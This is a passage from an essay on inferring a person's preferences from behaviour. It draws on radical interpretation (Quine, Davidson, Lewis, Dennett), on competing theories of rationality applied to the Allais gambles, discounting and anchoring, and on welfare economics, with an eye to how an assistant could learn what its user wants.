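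Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, rather than that the translators lacked evidence. He thought that if the physical facts don't settle what a speaker means, there is nothing to settle, and that the relevant facts for translation are the speaker's dispositions to respond, which fit both translations. Quine was writing about words, but the same reasoning would apply to an observer who knew the runner's whole policy and counted nothing else as evidence. The account in which she wants to run and the negated account would be two translations of the same behaviour, and it would make no sense to ask which was true.

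Quine's translator also faces a small version of the problem of telling a reward from its opposite. She has heard two words that seem to mean "yes" and "no", but she doesn't know which is which. Quine suggested that she repeat the speaker's statements back to him. The word he usually answers with is probably "yes". This works if people mostly agree with what they have just said. If the speaker rejected all his own statements, the translator would get the two words the wrong way round, but she has no reason to take that possibility seriously.

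Indeterminacy is easier to accept in translating a word for "rabbit" than in working out what someone wants. Two translators with different dictionaries could both ask for rabbit stew and get the same meal, but an assistant's view of what the runner wants can change whether it books her a running partner. If there were no fact about what she wants, an assistant that sent her running every evening and one that never let her run would be equally correct about her. That is a good reason to doubt that her behaviour is the only relevant evidence, or that all compatible pairs of planner and reward function are equally good interpretations of it.

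Quine's student Donald Davidson gave the interpreter a rule for choosing between interpretations. An interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker believes nor what his words mean, so she can't use one to work out the other. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) proposes working out both at once, with decision theory as a model. Someone's choice between gambles depends on both how much he wants the prizes and how likely he thinks they are, and a theorist has to separate the two.

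Davidson's *principle of charity* narrows the options. Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) quotes Davidson as looking for a theory on which the speaker is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by the interpreter's own standards. A negated pair on which the runner always pursues what she hates would fail this test badly. But charity could also lead an interpreter who thinks running wastes an evening to conclude that the runner wants to rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some indeterminacy remains on Davidson's view too, since rival interpretations can meet all the objective criteria.

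### Solving for Karl

David Lewis extended the problem from what a speaker's words mean to everything the speaker believes and desires. He imagined a man called Karl and an interpreter who knows every physical fact about him, including his history, the charge of every particle in his body and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could find them out in practice. He presupposed that if anything determines them, the physical facts do, so two physically identical Karls could not want different things.

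This starting point is richer than the one in Theorem 1, since a policy leaves out how the brain produces it. Lewis also gives the interpreter six constraints, two of which matter most here:

- Under the *Rationalization Principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him.
- Under the *Principle of Charity*, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. In Lewis's more careful version, Karl and the interpreter share roughly the same basic values and ways of learning, and differ because they have had different evidence. Training can also change people's values a little. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

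Taken alone, the Rationalization Principle favours the negated account, on which the runner wants to avoid running, by five to one. Her behaviour fits that want on all five weekday evenings, but fits a want to run only on Saturday, one evening in six.

Her other habits change this. Suppose that 35 of the 40 habits described earlier, such as buying running shoes and entering races, make sense only if she wants to run, and the other five make sense only if she doesn't. The original account then explains 36 of her 46 actions as sensible, and the negated account explains 10. So we can distinguish a reward from its opposite by preferring the account that makes more of a person's actions sensible, but only if we have seen enough varied behaviour.

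The greedy pair explains all 46, because it gives her a separate want for everything she does, including one to set an alarm and another to switch it off. To reject it, an interpreter has to be charitable about her values as well as her rationality. Few interpreters would understand having those wants in her place, but most can understand someone who wants to be fit and gets tired.

Lewis expected some cases to have no single answer, because no interpretation fits every constraint perfectly and different compromises are possible. He thought the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. The smoker looks like another, since neither wanting cigarettes nor wanting to stop explains both the purchases and the courses. But Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could differ about someone's desires and both fit all the constraints perfectly. He wrote that if anyone proved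 this possible, they would have shown that some constraint was still missing. He admitted that this was a credo and not an argument.

On this view, the theorems about planners and rewards show that we need more constraints than compatibility with behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and call the additional constraints normative assumptions, but they disagree with Lewis about where these come from. For Lewis, they are platitudes of common sense that together define what a desire is, so an interpreter who ignored them would be talking about something other than desire. On his account, a discovery about dopamine could help to show which state in Karl's brain best fits the common-sense description, but it could not replace the platitudes.

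Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that he had posed the problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind of being. If facts about other people matter, the runner's weekday wish could count as a want because the same sort of state usually gets people out of the house, even though it seldom gets her out.

### What a lectern wants

According to Daniel Dennett, a thing really has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict a wide variety of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this approach the *intentional stance*. The observer works out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer begins with ordinary wants such as survival, comfort and food, and adds a strange or harmful want only if a special story explains it.

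Dennett considers an objection about the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which perfectly predicts that it will stay put. He replies that the prediction is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and the speaker chose its beliefs and wants to fit. The greedy pair has the same fault. Its reward is a copy of the runner's policy, so an observer has to know everything she does before writing the reward down.

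The negated account can still be used to predict what the runner will do. An observer could assume that the runner hates running and is bad at avoiding it, work out what someone like that would do, and get the same predictions as from the original account. Dennett's method starts by assuming that the runner is rational, so it excludes the negated account even though that account predicts equally well.

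Dennett also expects the method to give no clear answer when people contradict or deceive themselves, and he thinks there is then no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. Two rival interpretations may be about equally good, and people from different cultures may reasonably prefer different ones. He regards the possibility of radically different interpretations as practically negligible for creatures as complex as humans. But he doesn't say that milder disagreements are harmless, and one about the smoker is enough to change what an assistant buys for him.

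### A stance or a natural fact

Armstrong calls the division into planner and reward a stance, not a natural fact. The idea of a stance comes from Dennett, who uses it to predict what someone will do. Armstrong uses it to find out what someone prefers, so that a machine can satisfy those preferences.

The change of purpose removes a check. Dennett says people are free to adopt the stance, but that its success or failure is perfectly objective. If an observer predicts that the runner will go out on Tuesday and she stays in, the observer was wrong. There is no similar test of whether an assistant has satisfied her, because anyone running it would already need to know what counts as satisfaction. She might thank the assistant for booking a partner, but the tester would have to interpret her thanks just like her other behaviour.

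A realist could reply that people often need a point of view to notice something that exists anyway. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They can predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he dials to order 500 shares, without thinking of him as wanting anything. But there are countless other ways of placing the same order, with much the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't know this would have missed a real pattern. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett similarly argues that a centre of gravity is real because it is a good abstract object, even though no one can touch it. He contrasts it with a trivial abstract object, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost.

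*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests how to recognise a useful pattern of this kind. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. No single chemical mechanism is likely to explain exactly those behaviours, but saying that the animal wants food unites them. The runner's shoes, race entries and alarms likewise have little in common except that they help her to run. But the driver may take her old route because the sight of one junction triggers the same turn every morning. That mechanism would fully explain the behaviour, so there would be less reason to add that she wants to go that way.

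Identifying a want by the behaviours it unites doesn't determine the sign of the reward, because "hates running and is bad at avoiding it" unites the same behaviours as "likes running". The realist's best answer is that "want" partly means a state that tends to bring about its object. Negating the planner and the reward together would then change only the notation, as swapping the labels on electric charge does. The negation becomes dangerous if a machine keeps the negated reward, −R, but not the negated planner, and maximises −R. A machine that minimised −R would still help the person run, for example by booking a running partner.

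Much therefore depends on whether a person could want the opposite of nearly everything she pursues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as a possibility that a preference for simple models cannot rule out. For Lewis, anything that broke the constraints so thoroughly would not count as a set of desires. The realist has the stronger argument here, because it is hard to say what would make it true that someone who trained cheerfully all her life had always wanted to avoid running. But the argument weakens as the conflict becomes more even. The smoker's pull toward cigarettes, pleasure in them and wish to stop may all be real, and Armstrong is right that someone still has to choose which of them the assistant will serve.

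### Is a want an "ought"?

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their first theorem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

The comparison needs defending, because "she wants to run" looks like a description, and it can be true of someone who ought to stay at home with an injured knee. The need for an assumption about the planner doesn't make the reward an "ought" either. Suppose a thermometer of unknown design reads 40. Nobody can infer the temperature without assuming something about how the thermometer works, since it might use Celsius or Fahrenheit, or be stuck, but the temperature is still a fact. By itself, Theorem 1 shows only that one fact leaves another undetermined, which is common in science.

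One defence is that judgements about wants already contain standards. Saying that the runner fails on weekday evenings implies a standard that she falls short of. Dennett tells observers to attribute the desires a system ought to have, and Lewis says that Karl should be interpreted as desiring what he ought to desire. If those rules define wanting, then every statement about what someone wants includes a judgement about what they ought to want.

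This defence only partly succeeds. People chose the rules of football, but under those rules it is a fact that a particular tackle was a foul. Similarly, people could agree on a standard for telling wants from mistakes, and by that standard it would be a fact that the runner wants to run. But observation can't settle which standard to choose, and theories of rationality offer several.

A better defence relies on what the reward is for. Armstrong and Mindermann want to give it to a machine that will maximise it, so calling something the reward amounts to saying that the machine ought to pursue it. Hume's point applies to that step. It may be true that the smoker feels a strong pull towards cigarettes, no longer enjoys them much and hopes to stop. Even together, these facts don't imply that an assistant should order another packet, or that it should refuse to.

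## How theories of rationality sort mistakes from preferences

A theory of rationality is a standard for how people ought to choose. An observer who adopts one can attribute whatever falls short of it to the planner and infer the reward from the rest. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have defended several such standards, which differ on three well-known patterns of choice. The reward an observer infers from the same behaviour therefore depends on which standard they use.

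### The Allais gambles

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe a lunch break at a conference in Paris in May 1952. The economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, who had come to present his theory of rational choice, to choose between some gambles. Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives the gambles with these prizes:

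| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second, as Savage did. Under *expected utility theory*, a person gives each outcome a utility, multiplies it by its probability, and takes the gamble with the highest total. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of u. Taking the certain million implies that 1 > 0.10u + 0.89, so u is below 1.1. Taking the riskier gamble in the second choice implies that 0.10u > 0.11, so u is above 1.1, and no value of u fits both choices.

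A set of 100 lottery tickets makes the conflict easier to see:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes. Savage's *sure-thing principle* is that such tickets should make no difference to her decision. Without them, the two choices are identical. When Savage looked at the gambles this way, he switched to the safer gamble in the second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

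An observer who wants to learn someone's reward from these two choices has three options:

| Which choice is the mistake | What the observer infers |
|---|---|
| The second (Savage's view of his own case) | u is below 1.1 |
| The first | u is above 1.1 |
| Neither | u is above 1.1, but getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than merely getting nothing |

The last option works if, for example, u is 1.2 and regret subtracts 2. In the first choice, the riskier gamble is then worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice, the riskier gamble is worth 0.12 and the safer one 0.11. These differences affect other decisions. If u is below 1.1, an assistant should prefer a 56% chance of $1 million to a 50% chance of $5 million. If u is 1.2, it should prefer the chance of $5 million.

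The pattern is less common when the money is real. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko in which only 16% of respondents' choices showed it. In a similar pattern, the *common ratio effect*, people switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when every chance of winning shrinks by the same factor. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) notes that random error can cause this even in someone who maximises expected utility.

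Suppose, for example, that everyone is a Boltzmann planner with β = 1, and that the safer gamble's expected utility is 2 higher than the riskier one's for each of them. About 88% will choose the safer gamble. If every chance of winning is cut to a tenth of its original value, the difference in expected utility falls to 0.2 and only 55% will choose the safer gamble. About 40% of people will then switch from safer to riskier and about 7% will switch the other way, although they all have the same preferences. But in Allais's own gambles, the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices, so Boltzmann errors would produce equal numbers of switches in each direction.

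### A hundred today or 110 tomorrow

The second pattern concerns waiting. Suppose a woman values an amount A after a delay of D days at A/(1 + 0.2D), which is the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues built into their program:

| | Smaller, sooner | Larger, later |
|---|---|---|
| Starting today | 100 now: 100 | 110 tomorrow: 110/1.2 ≈ 91.7 |
| Starting in 30 days | 100 in 30 days: 100/7 ≈ 14.3 | 110 in 31 days: 110/7.2 ≈ 15.3 |

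A person may take 100 now over 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. Someone who discounts at a constant rate would wait the extra day in both cases or in neither, a property economists call *stationarity*.

She can violate stationarity without changing her mind, since she states both preferences today. She changes her mind only if she takes the 100 when day 30 arrives. In a 2015 experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, at least half of the participants kept to their earlier choices, and about a quarter of those still violated stationarity.

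Suppose an assistant is holding her money on day 30. If her real preference is the one she stated a month ago, the assistant should wait a day and give her 110, but if her real preference is the one she has now, the assistant should give her the 100 today.

### A bottle of wine and a social security number

The third pattern is anchoring. In one of the six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec offered business students several products, including wine, chocolates and computer equipment. For each product, a student first said whether she would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then gave the most she would pay.

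The digits are effectively random, so they contain no information about the wine. But *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports that students with numbers in the lowest fifth priced a 1998 Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, while those in the highest fifth priced it at $27.91. The students' later valuations were still consistent with their first ones, with higher prices for better or larger products. Ariely and colleagues concluded that this consistency can create the illusion of stable underlying preferences.

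Later experiments have made the size of the effect doubtful. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, re-examined anchoring for ordinary goods and found only very weak effects. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and reported that strong early results gave way to weaker and less consistent ones. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the results of one supposed failure to replicate the original finding were entirely consistent with it. Even if the effect is small, an assistant shopping for the student still has to decide which price to use.

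### Coherence with the axioms

The oldest standard requires only that a person's preferences be consistent. She may want anything, but if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C, and she must not let outcomes that two gambles share affect her choice between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of such axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Savage extended the result to people who have to judge the probabilities for themselves.

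By this standard, anyone who makes both of the usual Allais choices has made a mistake. The woman who prefers 100 now has made a mistake only if she goes back on her plan on day 30. Anchoring is harder to detect because each student gave only one price for the wine, and her prices for different products were coherent, so nothing she actually did breaks an axiom. Her policy is incoherent because she would have given a different price for the same wine if her number had been different.

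Coherence alone does not show which preference to correct. Dietrich and colleagues imagine someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If her true preferences are consistent, at least one of these choices is wrong, but the axioms do not identify which one. Likewise, an observer who knew only the axioms could infer from the Allais choices either that u was above 1.1 or that it was below 1.1.

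The standard can also become empty, because an observer who could always divide outcomes more finely would never find a mistake. For example, the Allais choices satisfy the axioms if "nothing, after turning down a certain million" counts as a different outcome from "nothing". The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we therefore need a further rule about which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about. Such a rule limits what people may want, in addition to requiring that their wants be consistent.

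### The best use of limited thought

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed a standard that takes account of the cost of thinking in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). A person is *resource-rational* if she uses the mental strategy h that maximises

E[u(result of using h)] − E[cost of using h],

where u is the utility of the result and the cost covers the time and mental effort that the strategy takes. A strategy that gives slightly worse answers may be the best one if it is much quicker.

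Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues applied this idea to anchoring in 2018. In their model, people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate in steps until further adjustment isn't worth the effort. Suppose a student would value the wine at $20 after enough thought. Each round of thought halves her error and takes effort she values at $1, and on average she loses $1 for every $10 of error that remains. Another round is then worthwhile only if her error is above $20. If she starts from $84, her error falls from $64 to $32 and then to $16, so she stops there and would pay up to $36. If she starts from $10, she stops at once and would pay up to $10. The two prices differ even though she thinks for as long as is worthwhile in both cases.

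The price she gives is wrong by her own standards, although she reached it sensibly. An observer who knew all this would infer a reward based on $20, and an assistant with more time to think should use that figure. But the model doesn't explain why she should start from a social security number, which she knows to be irrelevant. It also assumes that she has an underlying valuation of $20, which Ariely and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt.

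Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson gave a similar account of discounting in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). They assume a perfectly patient person whose estimates of future rewards get noisier the further ahead she looks. She should therefore shrink each estimate towards what she expected beforehand. If she expected a reward of zero, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay D, she should multiply her estimate by 1/(1 + αD), where α is the noise variance added per day divided by the variance of rewards. With α = 0.2, this is the woman's formula. On this account the woman is perfectly patient, and an assistant that can see the future more clearly should get her the 110.

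In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued that someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding should give extra attention to the most extreme ones. In the Allais gambles, a person who does this might give too much weight to the 1% chance of getting nothing when she could have had a certain million. If so, she has used a good strategy, but more thought should lead her to a coherent pair of choices.

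This standard gives an observer a planner that is neither perfect nor arbitrary, but almost any behaviour could be the best use of some set of limits. If organising a run takes enough mental effort, a runner who stays on the sofa is making the best use of her limited capacity. The observer therefore needs evidence about people's limits beyond the choices those limits are meant to explain, such as how long people take to decide and how their answers change when more is at stake.

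### Fit to the environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it. For example, a fielder can usually catch a ball by running so that it stays at a constant angle in his view, without calculating where it will land. Gigerenzer calls such a rule *ecologically rational* if it suits its environment. In his view, a rule that breaks an axiom but gets good results quickly doesn't need correcting.

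He, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig proposed a rule of this kind for gambles, the *priority heuristic*, in 2006:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcome. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

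In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes of the two options are $1 million and nothing. They differ by more than a tenth of $5 million, so the rule selects the certain million. In the second choice, both worst outcomes are nothing, and their chances are nearly the same (89% and 90%), so the rule selects the chance of $5 million. Someone who followed this simple rule would therefore make both of the usual choices. Protecting against the worst outcome is often wise when the stated chances are guesses, but that doesn't show it is wise when they are exact, as they are here.

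Fit to the environment can also justify some discounting. Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that a promised reward may disappear before it arrives. Suppose it disappears at a constant but unknown rate, and the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 a day. The chance that the reward survives for D days is then 1/(1 + 0.2D), which is the woman's formula. She is then right to take 100 now over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 may disappear before she gets it.

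But if the promise is still good on day 30, she has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that it lasts one more day is 7/7.2, or about 97%, so waiting for 110 is worth about 107 and she should wait. Sozou's argument therefore justifies the preferences she states today, but not taking the 100 on day 30.

Anchoring may come from a habit that usually works. A shop's asking price is some evidence of quality, so someone who knows little about wine does well to take it into account. A social security number has nothing to do with the wine's quality, so the same habit misleads the students in the experiment. An observer using this standard would call the students' prices a mistake, but would be slower to correct a customer who was influenced by a price tag.

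### What survives reflection

Another standard, derived from Rawls's reflective equilibrium between principles and particular judgements, is the person's own judgement after she has thought about the matter. Rawls gave no weight to judgements people make when upset or frightened. Dietrich and colleagues quote a simpler test from the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, under which a way of behaving is rational for someone if she does not want to change it after seeing it analysed.

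Savage passed this test only after changing his second choice. Dietrich and colleagues describe how Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried it on 29 people in 1974. At first, 59% made the Allais choices. Slovic and Tversky gave that group Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S, and gave everyone else an argument for Allais's side, attributed to a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's.

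This result is weak evidence by itself because the experiment involved so few people and no real money, but larger experiments have since tested the question in more than one way. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explained six axioms to participants and asked, for each one, whether they wanted it used to make choices for them. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time, but accepted the opposite rules, such as giving C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C, only about 10% of the time. People who had accepted an axiom still broke it about as often as everyone else. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choice of gamble in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

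In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the silly rules had made the axioms look better than they were. They left those rules out and chose gambles for which regret could be a reason to break an axiom. They let everyone revise, including people who had rejected an axiom from the start. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They also report that later experiments with modern methods support Slovic and Tversky's result.

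The two experiments used different axioms and definitions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But both experiments suggest that what people endorse on reflection depends partly on how someone presents the question. Dietrich and colleagues find this even in Savage's case. He changed his mind because he approved of thinking about the gambles as tickets rather than as percentages, not because he had misread the gambles, miscalculated, or lost control of himself. Other people may not approve of thinking about them that way.

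People also differ in whether they want protection from their own impatience. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or target the customer had chosen. About 28% accepted. Those customers apparently wanted to guard against a later wish to withdraw, but the others could have refused for many reasons, such as expecting to need the money.

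Reflection most clearly identifies anchoring as a mistake, because hardly anyone would defend paying more for wine because of a social security number. But a student who rejects her original price still has to name another, and she may not find one by reflecting. More thought doesn't always help, either. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) cite research by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which political loyalties made people worse at interpreting data about gun control. Being good with numbers could make it easier to explain away an unwelcome result.

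### Rationality as a learned norm

Leibo and colleagues go further and treat rationality itself as a social norm. In their theory, people mostly act by asking themselves what someone like them would do in their situation. Listing the options, estimating their consequences and choosing the best is one method among many. Economists and engineers learn it from their teachers, and their colleagues penalise them for departing from it, for example by rejecting an economics paper that violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

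Other communities have other methods. Leibo and colleagues mention expert bow makers among the Hadza in Tanzania, who make very effective hunting bows without fully understanding the trade-offs in their design. Most explained their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way", which is a good reason by their community's standards.

Leibo and colleagues do not discuss the three cases, but their theory implies that whether each choice is a mistake depends on the community. A statistician who makes the Allais choices at work has broken a rule of her profession. Somebody who turns down a gamble that could lose her family a guaranteed million may be doing what her neighbours expect of a sensible person. Taking 100 now may look foolish to people with reliable banks and prudent to people without them.

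Attitudes to waiting vary with circumstances. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries. They found the familiar departures from constant discounting everywhere, but people facing high inflation and inequality were more likely to favour sooner rewards or choose inconsistently. Attitudes to contradiction may also differ. Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett reported in 1999 that American students given two conflicting claims tended to side more firmly with one, while Chinese students tended to find some truth in both.

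Someone could object that a whole community can be wrong. If everyone in a casino believes that red is due after a run of black, the belief is acceptable there, but people who bet on it still lose money. Leibo and colleagues can fairly reply that their account describes which behaviour people call rational, not which behaviour they should call rational. But an assistant needs an account of what people should call rational, and it also has to choose between communities when its user belongs to several.

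Leibo and colleagues also think people construct their preferences from memories and social surroundings, and they criticise inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that the reward stays fixed. Someone who loved rock music and now loves electronic music need not have been mistaken at either time, but an observer who fits a single reward to both periods will treat the change of taste as a mistake.

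The table gives each standard's verdict on the three cases. Some verdicts are inferences, because the original sources do not discuss every case.

| Standard | Allais choices | Preferring 100 now, then 110 in 31 days | Anchored price for wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | mistake, though either choice could be the wrong one | mistake only if she changes her mind on day 30 | mistake, visible only in what she would have paid with another number |
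| Resource rationality | sensible shortcut with an imperfect result | patience with limited foresight | sensible adjustment from a poor starting point |
| Ecological rationality | preference, if guarding against the worst usually pays | preference today if promises are unreliable, but a mistake to switch on day 30 | mistake, from a habit that works in shops |
| Endorsement on reflection | mistake for some people, preference for others | mistake for those who want to bind themselves | mistake for almost everyone |
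| Learned norm | depends on the community | depends on the community | mistake wherever people expect a reason for a price |

### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

Some philosophers have doubted that experiments could ever convict people of irrationality in general. L. Jonathan Cohen made the best-known case for this in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). His argument has four steps:

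1. A theory of correct reasoning has to rest on people's considered intuitions about particular inferences, because there is nothing else to test it against.
2. A psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their *competence*, rests on the same intuitions. Linguists likewise work out a speaker's grammar from which sentences she accepts.
3. The two theories therefore describe the same rules, and people's competence cannot fall short of the standard.
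4. When people give wrong answers in an experiment, the cause must be something else. They may have slipped, as speakers do when they lose track of a long sentence. They may never have learned the relevant mathematics. Or the experimenter may have applied the wrong standard.

Cohen's argument would support the people who kept their choices in the Allais gambles after hearing from Dr S. On this view, a conflict between their considered intuitions and the sure-thing principle would be a reason to doubt the principle rather than their rationality.

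In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a difficulty for the first step. Many gamblers believe that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Some would accept this as a general principle and apply it consistently, so their principles and intuitions agree, but the belief is still unjustified. One response is to require *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. The gamblers would then probably give up their belief. But if the standard is what people would accept after learning probability theory, their present competence can fall short of it.

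The comparison with grammar also fails, because a language's correct grammar is whatever its speakers use, while a coin tends to land heads about half the time whatever anyone feels about it. In 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West added evidence about individuals. They found that people who make errors on one problem are often more likely to make errors on others, and that people with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability tend to make fewer errors. Random slips alone would not produce the first pattern, so this counts against them as the whole explanation, though not against Cohen's suggestion that some people lack the relevant training.

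Cohen's argument is more convincing for gambles with known odds than for beliefs about coins, since nothing outside the person shows how much regret should matter to her. Even if he was right about competence, an assistant would still have to find the slips, because the runner could have a flawless ability to reason and still stay on the sofa five evenings a week.

### The same problem in welfare economics

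Economists who advise governments have to decide which policies make people better off. They traditionally assumed that people are better off with what they choose, which is the revealed-preference method applied to policy. This assumption doesn't determine which option is better for someone who chooses differently when only the presentation seems to differ.

Many behavioural economists responded by looking for the preferences a person would have without her errors. Dietrich and colleagues quote Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's aim in *Nudge* of making people better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In terms of planners and rewards, this attributes these four kinds of limit to the planner and treats the remaining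 choices as evidence of the reward.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid judging which choices are errors as far as possible. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they separate the options in a choice from its *ancillary conditions*, such as the order of the options or the time of the decision. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the conditions. If her choice depends on the conditions, they make no claim about which is better.

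This method accepts both Allais choices, because they involve different options. It stops accepting both only if the person reverses one of them when someone redraws the gambles as tickets, as Savage did. If the woman with the money ranks 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31 differently depending on when she is asked, the method does not rank them. If the most a student would pay for the wine ranged from $8.64 to $27.91 depending on her number, an assistant should buy the bottle at $5 and refuse it at $40, but the method gives no guidance at $15.

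The result is a partial ranking instead of a reward function, and it ranks fewer options when people are more easily influenced. Bernheim and Rangel let an economist fill the gaps by discarding some choices, for example when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. This again requires a judgement about which choices are mistakes, though a narrower one than Thaler and Sunstein need.

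Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that choices can reveal mistakes if the economist assumes a little about what people want. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads five times, and a man would rather receive $10 if the next toss is tails than $11 if it is heads. If we assume he cares about the money and not about which side comes up, he must believe that tails is more likely, and this false belief costs him 50 cents on average. Without that assumption, his choice could just mean that he likes tails. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption, though it is one of the safest of its kind.

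Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the search for error-free preferences in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become actions. But psychologists have not found such an agent, and removing errors of attention or reasoning does not necessarily leave consistent preferences. Someone with perfect attention and self-control might still want cake more when it is at the front of a counter. She knows where it is and how it will taste, so she is not making an error that could be corrected.

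This is close to saying that the decomposition into planner and reward is a fiction, with the inner agent as the reward and the shell as the planner. Dietrich and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Savage, whose two original preferences conflicted. Neither preference came from the kind of error that behavioural economists claim to remove, so their methods could not have corrected the conflict. I-know-better corrections of the Allais choices therefore need support from outside psychology.

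Even if the critique is right, people can still make mistakes by their own standards. A shopper who picks up decaffeinated coffee because she misread the label has made one, and correcting it doesn't require assuming an inner agent. But the critique does undermine the expectation that a complete and consistent reward would remain if every such mistake were corrected.

### Where the standards agree

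Misreading the label is a mistake by all five standards. The shopper's choice didn't satisfy her preferences, it saved her almost no effort, it would serve her badly in any ordinary shop, she would disown it at once, and so would her friends. The same is true of most simple factual errors, such as missing a race because the date in the calendar was wrong. An assistant could correct these errors without taking a side in the debate.

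The standards also agree about an option that is worse however things turn out. Agreement weakens when an option is worse only in its overall chances. Herweg and colleagues give an example with a random number from 1 to 100:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only a 38% chance. Gamble 1 pays €0.36 more on average, and no one who cared only about money would choose Gamble 2. But someone who takes Gamble 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that she could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42% of 90 people chose the worse gamble. As with the Allais choices, whether they made a mistake depends on whether avoiding regret is a legitimate aim. Of the four axioms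 Herweg and colleagues tested, the one that choosing Gamble 2 violates was the only one for which intentional violations did not clearly outnumber mistakes.

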